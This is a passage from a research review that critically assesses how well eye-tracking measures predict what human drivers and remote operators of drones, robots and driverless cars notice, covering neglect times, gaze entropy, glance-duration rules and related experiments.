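The network classified 72.3% of objects correctly, compared with 53.0% for labelling every object "unaware" and 46.9% for the rule. It found 77% of the objects that drivers were unaware of. But 27% of its "unaware" labels were wrong, and each such error could produce a needless alert in a warning system.

The labels may explain part of the rule's failure. A driver who reported a car 15 seconds ago still counts as aware of it, even if he has forgotten it, whereas the rule considers only the last 10 seconds. And a driver who has noticed a car but not yet pressed the button counts as unaware of it.

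The two simulator results look much better than the one from real roads:

| Experiment | Measure of awareness | Always giving the commoner answer | Fixated means noticed | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: 44 people, driving videos | Freeze probes | 55.8% | 54.9% | 72.4% |
| Biswas and colleagues: 20 drivers, virtual reality | Button presses | 53.0% | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Stapel and colleagues: 13 drivers, real junctions | Recognition test | – | – | Gaze did not predict recognition |

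In the simulators, the learned models beat guessing by 17 to 19 points. In Delft, gaze could not predict which road users drivers would later recognise. However, the Delft model used only gaze, while the two simulator models also had information about the objects, and the Delft recognition test partly measured forgetting.

### One score for the whole scene

Other researchers have predicted how much a driver knows about the traffic overall. Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2022), in *Using Eye-Tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, analysed an experiment on Level 3 automation, in which a driver may do other things until the car asks them to take over. The paper's summary reports 33 people and 32 videos, while its methods section reports 32 people and 33 videos; either way, there were 1,056 viewings. Each video lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed a three-lane road with five or six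 other vehicles. Participants then rebuilt the scene from memory. The researchers measured how many vehicles participants placed, how accurate the distances were and how well participants judged whether each vehicle was slower or faster than their own, and combined these into one score from 0 to 1.

A model using only gaze and pupil measurements predicted this score with an average error of 0.096 and a correlation of 0.719, which accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. The most useful measurement was the number of fixations on the rear-view mirror, with more fixations predicting a better score. More fixations on the road ahead went with a worse score, probably because they left less time for the mirrors. A monitoring system that simply rewarded drivers for looking straight ahead would therefore tend to favour those with worse scores.

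Some of the correlation probably reflects the length of the videos. When Zhou and colleagues gave the model other information besides gaze, video length became the most important input, and one-second videos lowered the predicted score. The gaze-only model did not receive the length, but the gaze data partly revealed it, because a one-second video allows only a few fixations. The researchers also don't say whether the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. Such overlap could make the model look better than it would be with a new driver.

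Even a perfect estimate of a driver's overall score would be of limited use for warnings, because a driver who placed five of six vehicles correctly would score well even if the sixth was braking.

### "Attended awareness"

*MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to supervision, in which 23 people watched driving videos as a safety driver might monitor an autonomous car and flagged anything risky. In some sessions the researchers blurred the video, turned it upside down or placed text over it that participants had to read. The study aimed to estimate "attended awareness", the parts of a scene that a person has attended to recently and is probably still aware of.

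One neural network takes in video and imprecise gaze data and produces a map of estimated awareness across the image. It is built on the assumptions that people become aware of what they look at, that awareness fades and moves with objects, and that the total amount stays about constant. In one recording, a participant looked at the car ahead and then began to read text. The map at first showed awareness in both places, but awareness around the car faded as the participant kept reading.

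This is a plausible account of a driver who picks up a phone, but the researchers didn't test what participants knew. Annotators watched about 54,000 short clips with the person's gaze marked, and rated from 1 to 5 whether that person was aware of a particular spot. The model therefore learned to reproduce the annotators' guesses, which were based on the same gaze data. Its training also pushed its awareness estimates towards the maximum wherever the gaze fell, so it is unlikely to identify drivers who look at something without noticing it.

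With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the model's mean squared error was 0.138, or a typical error of about 0.37. A simpler method, which blurred the gaze points and moved them along with the scene, had a mean squared error of 0.36 to 0.46, depending on how noisy the gaze data were. This is a very weak baseline, since always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

### Brain responses after a fixation

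If two drivers look at a pedestrian for 0.3 seconds and only one notices her, their gaze data may be identical, but their brain activity might differ. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Eye-Fixation Related Electroencephalography Technique for Predicting Situation Awareness*, with 30 people in three simulated automated drives. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and extracted the signal after each fixation on an element important for taking over control. After each drive, they asked freeze-probe questions and labelled each stretch of EEG by whether the participant answered correctly about the element they had looked at.

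The strength of slow rhythms over the frontal and temporal parts of the brain was related to correct answers, and a neural network predicted whether answers were correct with 88% accuracy. This is the highest accuracy among these experiments, but it isn't directly comparable with the 72% of the simulator models, because the method only works for elements that a person has fixated on. It can't be used when a driver notices the pedestrian in peripheral vision or never looks her way. How good 88% is also depends on how often people answered correctly. If they were right 80% of the time, always predicting a correct answer would be 80% accurate.

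The result is evidence that the brain's response to what a driver looks at contains some of the information missing from gaze data. Few drivers would wear electrodes at work, but researchers could use the method to check gaze-only models in the laboratory.

### How much does gaze add to the scene?

An awareness model can be fairly accurate without using any information about the individual driver, because nearly everyone notices a bus pulling out in front of them and many people miss a distant pedestrian in dark clothes. Zhu and colleagues note that awareness in their data depended strongly on the object and only weakly on the person. Adding properties such as contrast and motion raised their model's accuracy from 62.0% to 69.9%, a bigger gain than the 6 points over guessing from gaze and object position together. In the virtual-reality experiment, objects drivers were unaware of took up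 about one twentieth as much of the picture as those they were aware of, so size alone must have been a strong clue. The main comparisons in these two studies don't include a model that used only the scene, so they can't show how much gaze contributed.

In *Measuring and Predicting Driver Situation Awareness*, Xing (2024) used computer vision to estimate from road video where a driver's attention would go, then calculated gaze inputs from that estimate. These inputs predicted awareness about as well as inputs from a real eye tracker. Xing sees this as a cheap way to provide selective warnings without an eye tracker.

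The result is discouraging for detecting lapses. A system that uses only a view of the road will produce the same estimate for a driver who is watching the road and one who is reading a message. For it to perform as well as a system with an eye tracker, either the participants must have behaved so similarly that their individual gaze hardly mattered, or the model with the tracker must have used the gaze data poorly. If 90 of 100 drivers notice a van, a program that always predicts "noticed" is 90% accurate but misses all ten drivers who need a warning. To test whether gaze helps, researchers should compare drivers who encounter the same van at the same moment and check whether the model can identify the ten who did not notice it.

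### From watching videos to stepping in

None of these models has been shown to predict which hazards a Level 2 driver will miss on the road. Participants in the experiments knew researchers would test them, and in the virtual-reality study they had to search for road users to press the buttons. They drove or watched for minutes at a time, whereas a real supervisor may go weeks without having to intervene and never has to report what they have seen.

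Much of the work published since 2025 addresses the earlier step of identifying what drivers look at. *DriverGaze360* provides about a million 360-degree frames from 19 drivers and a model that predicts which objects drivers attend to. The 2026 systems by Cao and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues also output a gaze target. More accurate gaze targets should improve the inputs to an awareness model, but they don't show whether the driver noticed anything. *Modeling Drivers' Situation Awareness During Takeover Using Machine Learning and Explainable AI* (2026) finds that the number of fixations, total dwell time and number of gaze switches are strong predictors of awareness, and that the situation also changes how people look around.

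The link between awareness and intervention needs to be tested separately. In the data Zhou and colleagues used, people's awareness scores were only weakly to moderately related to whether they chose the right manoeuvre. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving*, used gaze to calculate separate scores for perceiving, understanding and anticipating, and all of them correlated with driving performance. As in the dial experiment, these correlations may only reflect differences between people, so they don't show that the scores can predict a missed hazard.

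In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the situation that matters most for Level 2 supervision, in which the automation fails to handle a hazard and gives no warning. They tested 48 drivers in a simulator. Some had a windscreen display that outlined the objects the car had detected, showed its planned path, or did both. Drivers who saw the outlines could tell that the car had not detected a pedestrian if she had no outline. The researchers' analysis suggests that such displays improved takeovers partly by raising awareness. However, the drivers rated their own awareness, and their ratings can't account for pedestrians they missed without realising it.

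This experiment links awareness to action, and the models described above link gaze to awareness. A convincing test would combine these links by estimating from gaze whether a driver is aware of a particular hazard just before the automation fails, then recording whether he brakes for it. *When Context Dominates* (2026) similarly notes that research on driver monitoring typically detects states such as distraction or high workload without connecting them to how drivers take over in specific situations.

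### Looking at the car that is about to hit you

In *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Karim and Qin measured how often people look at a road user that is about to be in a crash. Six volunteers each watched 100 five-second dashboard camera clips twice, and half of the clips contained a crash. In 557 of the 600 viewings of crash clips (92.8%), the volunteer fixated on a road user involved in the crash before it happened. On average, the first such fixation came 2.61 seconds before the crash.

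The researchers treat 92.8% as the most that people could have anticipated, since a fixation doesn't prove that the viewer perceived the risk. Yet they conclude that drivers are "highly reliable" at perceiving crash risks, which the data don't support. People routinely look at the vehicles in front of them, and a car that will swerve in 2.61 seconds may still look like any other car. The volunteers knew that crashes were common in the clips, and they saw each clip twice. Nobody asked them to press a button or say what they expected.

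To judge how strongly a fixation indicates that a viewer understood the danger, we would need to know how often people look without understanding it. Suppose that viewers fixate on the other car 95% of the time when they understand that it may hit them, and 90% of the time when they don't. If half of them understand, a fixation on the car raises the probability that a viewer understood the danger only from 50% to 51%.

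The 92.8% is not a strict upper limit either. The review *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* describes a study in which drivers responded to a hazard before they fixated on it. A driver who brakes as soon as something moves at the edge of his vision has understood enough to respond, but a system that waited for a fixation would count him as unaware.

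## Detecting a neglected vehicle when one operator supervises several

Before a system can estimate what an operator noticed about a vehicle, it has to determine whether the operator looked at that vehicle in time. An operator who supervises several vehicles has to look away from most of them most of the time, so looking away can't count as a lapse in itself. The operator neglects a vehicle only when they leave it unchecked for longer than is safe.

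### How long an operator can leave a vehicle alone

The *revisit interval* is the time from the start of one visit to a vehicle to the start of the next. It is close to what Mumaw and Billman call neglect latency in cockpits. The *neglect time* is how long the vehicle can go without attention before it needs some. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, took the second term from research on fan-out, the largest number of vehicles that one person can control. If a drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds, the operator can deal with five other drones before the first one needs attention again:

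vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 50/10 + 1 = 6

Later versions of the formula add waiting time to the interaction time, because a drone may have to wait until the operator notices it or finishes with another one. With 5 seconds of waiting per interaction, the result falls to 50/15 + 1 = 4.3, so the operator can handle only four drones.

Neglect time also changes from moment to moment. If a drone will reach a hazard in 20 seconds and the operator needs 8 seconds to reroute it, the neglect time is 12 seconds, whatever it was a minute ago. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, modelled how a robot's condition changes after the operator leaves it, given its condition at that moment. They used the model to calculate which robot an operator should attend to next in a simulated search mission.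 After testing this with operators, they concluded that operators should treat such calculations as guidance, not orders, because small changes in the mission can make the model wrong. The same caution applies to a program that detects neglect, because an operator who returns to a drone later than the model recommends may know something the model leaves out.

### How evenly shared attention misses half the warnings

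Suppose that an operator watches six drones on six screens, viewing each for 5 seconds in a fixed order. The revisit interval is 30 seconds. A warning then appears on one screen at a random moment and disappears after 10 seconds. The operator's visit overlaps with the warning if the warning begins during the visit or in the 10 seconds before it. That covers 15 of every 30 seconds, so half of the warnings come and go while the operator is looking at other drones. In general, up to a maximum of 100%:

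chance of overlap = (visit length + warning length) / revisit interval

Each drone gets a sixth of the operator's time in all three of these schedules:

| Length of each visit | Revisit interval | Dwell share per drone | Chance that a 10-second warning overlaps a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 12 seconds | 17% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 17% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 17% | 33% |

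Short visits give the highest chance under this formula, which counts even a momentary overlap. If the operator needs a full second to take in the warning, the chance falls from 100% to 83% for 2-second visits and from 50% to 43% for 5-second visits. Operators also lose time reorienting themselves whenever they switch drones, and shorter visits mean more switches.

The order of visits matters too. If the operator chooses the next drone at random from the other five, still viewing each for 5 seconds, the average revisit interval remains 30 seconds, but about 7% of the absences from a given drone last more than a minute. A 25-second warning would always overlap with a visit in the fixed order, but the operator would miss 27% of such warnings in the random order.

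A fixed order isn't ideal either because, as with Senders's dials, a sensible operator returns sooner to a drone that was close to trouble. The simplest neglect detector therefore keeps a clock for each vehicle, resets it when the operator looks at that vehicle, and raises an alert when the clock passes the vehicle's current neglect time.

### Predicting damage from fixations

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have developed more elaborate versions of this idea. Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010), in *Single operator, multiple robots*, proposed a model of an operator's situation awareness based on eye movements. McCurry and Trafton then helped build a model that predicts whether a drone will fly into a hazard, which the software can record directly. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, found that alerts based on this model halved the rate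 of damage compared with no alerts.

Gartenberg and colleagues describe how the later model works. Students supervised five simulated drones on a map with 18 hazard areas, one of which moved every four seconds. The drones flew in straight lines towards targets, and the students had to steer them around hazards. When a drone reached its target, the student searched a camera image for an object while the other drones kept flying. Every half second, the model estimated the probability of damage from three inputs:

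- how long the student took to look at the objects involved, such as the drone and the hazard in its path;
- how many times the student fixated on irrelevant objects;
- how much time remained before the drone would reach the hazard.

The hazard flashed if the probability was high enough. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the drone in danger, so a fixation on another drone that also needs help would count as irrelevant, even if looking there was the right decision.

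In their first experiment, with 22 students, Gartenberg and colleagues compared accurate alerts with alerts that came at the same times but made a random hazard flash. The students averaged 1.86 damage events with accurate alerts and 3.95 with misplaced ones. This shows that pointing at the right hazard helps, but not that the gaze data helped, since both groups had the same model.

The second experiment tested more directly whether gaze data made the alerts more effective. One group of students got the gaze-based alerts, and another got an alert as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard, wherever the student was looking. The group with gaze-based alerts had more damage events (3.77 against 2.70), but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.31). With only 45 students in total, the experiment can't rule out a real advantage for either method, but it gives no reason to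 think that eye tracking helped. Alerts without gaze data might therefore also have halved the damage rate in the earlier study.

Gaze-based alerts come later than simple alerts because the system has to wait to see whether the operator will look. On average, they came 27 seconds before the drone could reach the hazard, compared with 41 seconds for the simple alerts. Students who got the earlier alerts more often looked at the problem, decided to do something else first, and did not return in time. Those who got the later alerts more often missed the problem altogether, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. The best time for an alert therefore depends partly on whether operators are more likely to overlook a problem or to forget one they have put off.

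### Looking at the map and remembering it

A drone can also escape damage by luck, so some researchers test what operators know about their vehicles. In Coyne and Sibley's *Impact of Task Load and Gaze on Situation Awareness* (2015), 20 people each completed two 20-minute drone missions with three levels of task load. During each level, the simulation paused, the drones and targets reappeared at random places on the map, and participants had to put them back where they had been. When the load was high, participants spent less time looking at the map and reconstructed it less accurately.

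Coyne and Sibley suggest that gaze may therefore be a useful predictor of awareness in this work. That is plausible, but a heavy load could both reduce map-viewing and directly impair memory. A stronger test would check whether, under the same load, people who looked at the map less also remembered less.

One reason operators stop looking at the map is that their other tasks require them to look elsewhere. In *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015) used a version of the same simulator as Gartenberg and colleagues. They obtained usable gaze records from two people, one with four vehicles and one with eight. While these operators searched camera images for targets, 4% and 1% of their gaze data fell on the map, compared with 51% and 44% at other times. Searches made up 78% and 70% of their data, so for most of the mission both operators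 rarely looked at the map, which showed where their vehicles were going.

Two people are too few to establish how operators typically behave, but their records illustrate how an operator can neglect every vehicle at once while concentrating on a legitimate task. The study also lost data from two other participants because they squinted and leaned towards the screen to read text that was too small, so those gaps were not a sign of inattention either.

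### Gaze transition entropy

Revisit intervals describe one vehicle at a time. Gaze transition entropy summarises how predictable the order of looks is across all of them. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*, give the usual formula:

transition entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of transitions that lead to area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next fixation will be on area j when the current one is on area i. The result, in bits, is 0 if the current area always determines the next one and 1 if the next area is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A related measure, stationary entropy (−Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ), reflects how evenly looks are spread across areas and ignores their order.

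Consider an operator with two drones on two screens, whose fixations each last half a second. In each row below, the operator gives both screens equal time, but the probability of staying on the same screen for the next fixation differs:

| Chance that the next fixation stays on the same screen | Dwell share of each screen | Stationary entropy | Transition entropy | Average absence from a screen |
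|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 seconds |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 second |
| 90% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 50 seconds |

For the third row, the calculation is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47. Both screens give the same sum, so the average is also 0.47.

Dwell share and stationary entropy are identical in all four rows, while transition entropy varies. But transition entropy is close to zero both for an operator who switches screens every half second and for one who leaves each drone unwatched for 50 seconds at a time. A monitoring system that treated low entropy as a sign of orderly scanning would classify both operators as scanning well. Measuring how long each drone goes unwatched would be a better way to detect neglect.

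High entropy is just as ambiguous. An operator who looks around aimlessly has an unpredictable scan, and so does one who keeps breaking the usual order to check drones that are nearing hazards. The value also depends on how the analyst draws the areas and whether staying in the same area counts as a transition. If only switches count, an operator with two screens can only move to the other screen, so the entropy is zero however long they stay on each one.

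### Entropy and performance

The right amount of entropy depends on the task. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, people steered a moving marker, monitored a system and handled communications at the same time. Both kinds of entropy fell when the steering task required more continuous monitoring. The drop was appropriate because one part of the screen had become more important than the rest.

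Devlin and colleagues studied how entropy relates to performance as workload rises. Naval flight students looked for targets in up to 16 drone video feeds while also rerouting drones, dealing with fuel leaks and answering messages. Each feed was active for 10 seconds at a time. In the busiest periods, 13 to 16 feeds were active at once, so even a student who ignored the other tasks had less than 0.8 seconds for each feed. Workload rose to this level gradually, in steps or suddenly. The researchers analysed 95 sessions from 40 students.

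Students with higher stationary entropy were less accurate at all three rates of workload change. An increase of one standard deviation in this entropy was associated with a 4% to 6% drop in accuracy. Transition entropy did not significantly predict accuracy or response time. Students with longer fixations were more accurate when workload rose gradually or suddenly, possibly because they took in more information during each fixation.

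The areas in this analysis were five panels of the screen, not individual drones. One panel contained all the video feeds, and the researchers had told students to give target detection priority. Students who spread their attention more evenly across the panels therefore looked less at the most important one, which may explain why they did worse. The result doesn't imply that an operator should concentrate on a few drones and neglect the others.

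Devlin and colleagues call the measures predictive, but they calculated each measure once for a whole 15-minute session and related it to performance in that session. As with the sampling scores in the dial experiment, this may help to rank people, but it is not evidence that entropy can predict a particular miss.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Developing Eye Movement-based Situation Awareness Measurement in Multi-Module Operation*, tried to separate nuclear operators' looks within one reactor from their switches between reactors. They analysed 46 recordings of people diagnosing accidents in one or two simulated reactors, and measured situation awareness with SACRI, a freeze-probe method adapted for control rooms. Their formula combining gaze entropy within and between reactors accounted for 28% of the variation in awareness scores.

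This division would be useful for drones, because an operator might examine each drone methodically but switch between drones haphazardly. However, the evidence that switching matters is weak. Among the 21 recordings with two reactors, entropy between reactors had almost no correlation with awareness (−0.09). It correlated with awareness in the full data largely because it was zero by definition for everyone with one reactor, so it partly indicated how many reactors a person had. Entropy within reactors correlated more strongly with awareness, at −0.42 for people with one reactor and −0.49 for those with two.

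Kim and Kim say that the measure between reactors includes only switches from one reactor to the other. As explained above, this should always give zero with two reactors, but their values varied, so the calculation must have differed from the description. They also propose using the same formula for operators with three or more reactors, but they have no data from such operators, and the correlation among operators with two gives little support for it.

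### Robots that respond to the operator's attention

A system can change what a neglected vehicle does instead of alerting the operator. Slowing the vehicle down, for example, would give the operator more time. A ground robot travelling at 5 m/s reaches an obstacle 60 m away in 12 seconds, but at half that speed it takes 24 seconds.

*Multirobot Confidence and Behavior Modeling* (2021) tested a system of this kind with four small tracked robots. The software kept a number for each robot, which the researchers called "robot confidence", although it measured the operator's recent attention. It updated the number about 60 times a second:

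new value = the largest of: input, previous value − 1, and 0

The input was 240 when the operator fixated on the robot or gave it a command, and 0 otherwise. A single look therefore set the value to 240, and it fell to zero in about 4 seconds once the operator looked away. Unlike dwell share, this value depends on how the operator splits the time on each robot into visits. If an operator looks at four robots in turn for 1 second each, a robot's value never falls below about 60. With 5-second visits, each robot's value is zero for about 11 of every 20 seconds, even though its dwell share is still 25%.

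Twelve people each used the robots to search for hidden targets in nine 5-minute trials. In some trials, robots sped up when their attention value was high. In others, they slowed down when the value was low, and in the rest, attention did not affect their speed. The researchers expected both kinds of adjustment to improve the search, but neither had a detectable effect on the number of targets found or on efficiency.

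People found more targets in trials where the average attention value was higher, so the researchers suggest that the value could predict performance. But commands raised the value just as fixations did, and people could not find targets without commanding the robots. The relationship may partly mean that people who directed their robots more actively found more targets, which the researchers could have learned by counting mouse clicks.

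The experiment also didn't test whether slowing a neglected robot prevents accidents. The software stopped robots automatically just before they collided, so neglect wasted the operator's time but caused no damage. A fair test would need hazards that the automation sometimes fails to handle. Slowing down can also cause accidents, for example if a car brakes on a motorway because its remote supervisor has looked away.

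### Remote supervision of driverless cars

The methods above suit operators who are supposed to keep checking their vehicles. But remote agents for driverless cars mostly answer requests, so an agent who looks at none of the cars between requests has not neglected them. Constant checking would achieve little anyway. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent, an agent who viewed each car for 5 seconds in turn would return to it only every three and a half minutes, too seldom to catch a pedestrian stepping into the road.

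For this work, timing should start when a car sends a request for help. An eye tracker could record how long the agent takes to look at the request and which camera views the agent checks before answering. If the request is to pass a road crew, and the agent approves it after looking only at the front camera view, the agent may have missed a worker beside the car. The tracker could identify the unchecked view before the answer reaches the car. None of the drone and robot experiments described here tested this kind of work, so their results are at best a rough guide to how well this use of eye tracking would perform.

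The fan-out formula can still indicate whether an agent has enough time. If each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can keep up with 43 cars only if each car runs for about 21 minutes between requests and the requests arrive evenly. If a traffic-light failure causes ten cars to request help at once, the last car will wait four and a half minutes even if the agent works without a break. Eye tracking would show an attentive agent throughout, because the delay comes from the number of cars and not from a lapse.

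## Interpreting looks at phones, displays and other irrelevant objects

The driver monitoring systems in today's cars mostly measure how long the driver looks away from the road, and don't try to work out which road users the driver has noticed. Even a cabin camera with an error of several degrees can measure this, because a phone in the centre console is about 30 degrees below the road ahead, but it is much harder to tell what the look means.

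### What a look at the phone shows

The driver in the running example may miss nothing if he looks at his phone for two seconds while the street is empty. His peripheral vision still works while he reads.

Peripheral vision can be enough for staying in lane, but a car with Level 2 automation already does that by itself. The driver still has to respond to events that the car mishandles, such as a pedestrian stepping out. Peripheral vision is least useful for this, so a driver who is reading his phone will have trouble noticing those events.

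A look at a display can be relevant to supervising the vehicle. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), 34 people used a simulated car that sometimes drove itself and sometimes asked them to take over. During automated driving, they looked for long periods at a tablet that showed upcoming roadworks and whether the car's perception of its surroundings was excellent, medium or poor. This information is useful to someone who may have to take control. The researchers also merged the road and the landscape into one zone, so they counted looks at the scenery and looks at the traffic together.

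Drivers may need a display most when something has just gone wrong. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that after the automation switched itself off, drivers looked at the road for shorter periods and often looked back and forth between the road and the instrument cluster. They were probably trying to find out what had happened. A system that treated every look at the instruments as distraction would flag drivers most often just when they were trying to recover.

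### Four measures that can disagree

Analysts summarise looks away from the road in several main ways. Single-glance duration is the length of one uninterrupted look away. Total time away is the sum of all looks away within a window, such as the last 30 seconds. Road-centre share is the proportion of a period that the driver spends looking at the road ahead. *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, which used eye-tracking data from everyday driving, put this share at about 80% in routine driving and about 50% when drivers alternated between the road and another task.

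The fourth measure, an *attention buffer*, is a running balance. It drains while the driver's eyes are off the road, refills while they are on it, and signals inattention when it is empty. Suppose that a buffer holds at most 2 seconds, and drains and refills at a rate of 1 second per second. In this invented ten-second record, a driver keeps switching between the road and his phone:

| Time (seconds) | Looking at | Length of look away | Buffer at the end |
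|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.0 | Road | – | 2.0 |
| 1.0–2.5 | Phone | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5–2.8 | Road | – | 0.8 |
| 2.8–4.3 | Phone | 1.5 | 0 (empty from 3.6) |
| 4.3–4.6 | Road | – | 0.3 |
| 4.6–6.1 | Phone | 1.5 | 0 (empty from 4.9) |
| 6.1–6.4 | Road | – | 0.3 |
| 6.4–7.9 | Phone | 1.5 | 0 (empty from 6.7) |
| 7.9–8.2 | Road | – | 0.3 |
| 8.2–9.7 | Phone | 1.5 | 0 (empty from 8.5) |
| 9.7–10.0 | Road | – | 0.3 |

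All of these looks are acceptable under a rule that allows single looks of up to 2 seconds, because none lasts longer than 1.5 seconds. The buffer, however, runs out after 3.6 seconds and again during every later look. The driver looks at his phone for 7.5 of the 10 seconds, so his road-centre share is only 25%.

Another driver might watch the road for 7 seconds and then look at his phone for 3. His road-centre share is 70%, far better than the first driver's, but his single look at the phone breaks the 2-second rule. If the pedestrian steps out just as he looks down, he is in more danger of reacting too late, because he won't look up for 3 seconds, while the first driver would look up within 1.5. But the first driver may not learn much from looking at the road for 0.3 seconds, which is only enough time for about one fixation.

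The buffer's refill rate is therefore a guess about how quickly people regain their understanding of a scene. A fixed rate can't suit both an empty motorway, where 0.3 seconds may be plenty, and a busy junction, where a driver may need several seconds to find everything that has moved.

### What Tesla drivers looked at

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) describes in detail where drivers look when a car with Level 2 automation is steering. The researchers used 290 recordings from ordinary motorway trips in which drivers switched off Autopilot when there was no emergency. They modelled how long each glance lasted and where the next one went. By alternating between these two steps, the model can generate realistic sequences of glances, which engineers could use to test a warning rule before putting it in a car.

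*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* reports that drivers' glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving, and that fewer of their glances were driving-related, such as mirror checks. Their most frequent and longest glances away from the road were downwards or to the centre of the dashboard and were unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than 2 seconds. Glances at the road were about as long as in manual driving. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) report that drivers spent 76% of their time looking at the road in manual driving and 64% with the automation on.

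The 22% understates the exposure to long glances, because a hazard that appears at a random moment is more likely to fall within any given long glance than any given short one. For example, if 78% of glances at a phone last 1 second and 22% last 3 seconds, the long ones account for 46% of the time spent looking at the phone.

These recordings cover only the moments around a driver's decision to take over, so they can't show how drivers behave on a whole trip. Drivers may already be preparing to drive in those moments. They may also have taken over because traffic was getting heavier, which would make them look at the road more whether or not the automation was on.

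### Billboards that drivers remembered

Drivers can look at a billboard without taking it in. Jalal Eddine and colleagues used a surprise memory test to distinguish such looks from those in which drivers read the billboard. Twenty-seven people wore an eye tracker and drove a simulator for two ten-minute stretches, one manually and one with automation controlling speed and steering. Each stretch had ten billboards showing the logos of well-known brands. Afterwards, participants saw the 20 logos mixed with 15 others and had to identify the ones that had been on the road.

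| | Manual | Partly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on billboards | 12 | 23 |
| Total time fixating on billboards | 3.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Billboards fixated, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Billboards recognised, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Fixated billboards that were recognised | 51% | About 70% |
| Time on the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |

With the automation on, people looked at more billboards and remembered more of those they looked at. They also rated the drive as much less mentally demanding (10 versus 19 on a 21-point scale). Jalal Eddine and colleagues conclude that drivers had spare attention and gave some of it to the billboards. These results are good evidence that drivers were paying attention to the billboards and not just letting their eyes wander. Each person drove with and without automation, in an order that varied, so the study is also better evidence than the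 Tesla recordings that automation itself changes where people look.

The evidence that this is dangerous is much weaker. Jalal Eddine and colleagues argue that absorbed drivers would be slower to take control, but nobody in the experiment had to respond to a failure, and the researchers kept the road clear of other vehicles near each billboard. Looking at the billboards also accounts for little of the drop in time spent looking at the road and mirrors. Each of the ten billboards was visible for half a kilometre, or 18 seconds, for a total of about 180 seconds. The extra 3 seconds of fixations are less than 2% of that total, but the share of time on the road and mirrors fell by 23 percentage points, so the drivers must have spent most of the difference looking at something else.

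The results also suggest that people noticed some billboards with peripheral vision. Participants recognised slightly more billboards than they had fixated on, although they had forgotten many of those they did fixate on. The published averages imply that they recognised about 40% of the billboards without a recorded fixation, in both driving modes. They wrongly recognised only 9% of the logos that weren't on the road, so guessing explains little of this. They may have looked at some of these billboards without the tracker detecting it, or for less than the 150 milliseconds the researchers required. Even so, a missing fixation on a billboard was poor evidence that the driver hadn't noticed it.

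The researchers also report that, with the automation on, participants fixated on 2.7 of the first three billboards but only 2.1 of the last three. Given the total of 5.8, they would have fixated on just one of the four in between. That is hard to believe, so the apparent decline over time deserves little weight.

### Absorption in a screen

Two drivers who look at a screen for the same length of time may not be equally easy to interrupt. *Study tracks attention levels of drivers using auto-pilot mode*, from the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes two experiments at University College London that tested whether eye movements reveal the difference. Across the two experiments, 42 people searched a screen of coloured shapes. In the easy task they looked for an L among Ts, and in the demanding one they looked for a particular arrangement of parts and colours. When a tone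 sounded, they had to stop searching and press a button as fast as they could.

Participants responded more slowly during the demanding search. Their fixations were longer, and their eyes travelled a shorter distance between items. A machine learning model could identify which task a person was doing from their eye movements.

Senior author Nilli Lavie says that gaze patterns can therefore reveal a driver's readiness to respond to a warning. This claim goes further than the experiments, as UKRI describes them. The model distinguished two tasks that differed in what people had to look for as well as in how absorbing they were. A reader and a film viewer would also move their eyes differently, whichever of them was more absorbed. A stronger test would check whether longer fixations just before the tone predicted a slower response within the same task.

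The participants were responding to a tone, which people can hear while looking at a screen. The task resembles using automation that lets drivers do other things until it signals them to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no signal when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, so being easy to interrupt may not help.

Measuring absorption in a phone would also require better equipment than most cars have. A phone 7 cm wide, held 60 cm from the eyes, spans less than 7 degrees of visual angle. A constant error in the estimated gaze direction wouldn't matter much, because it cancels out when the tracker measures how far the eyes move. But random errors of a few degrees would look like eye movements across much of the screen.

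### Did looking away cause the failure?

Supervisors look away more in quiet periods, and these periods may also make them less alert. If they then miss a hazard, looking away may have caused the failure or may only have been another effect of the monotony. Sensible drivers also look at their phones when the road seems safe, which creates a bias in the opposite direction, because such glances can be common in recordings without incidents even if each one adds some risk.

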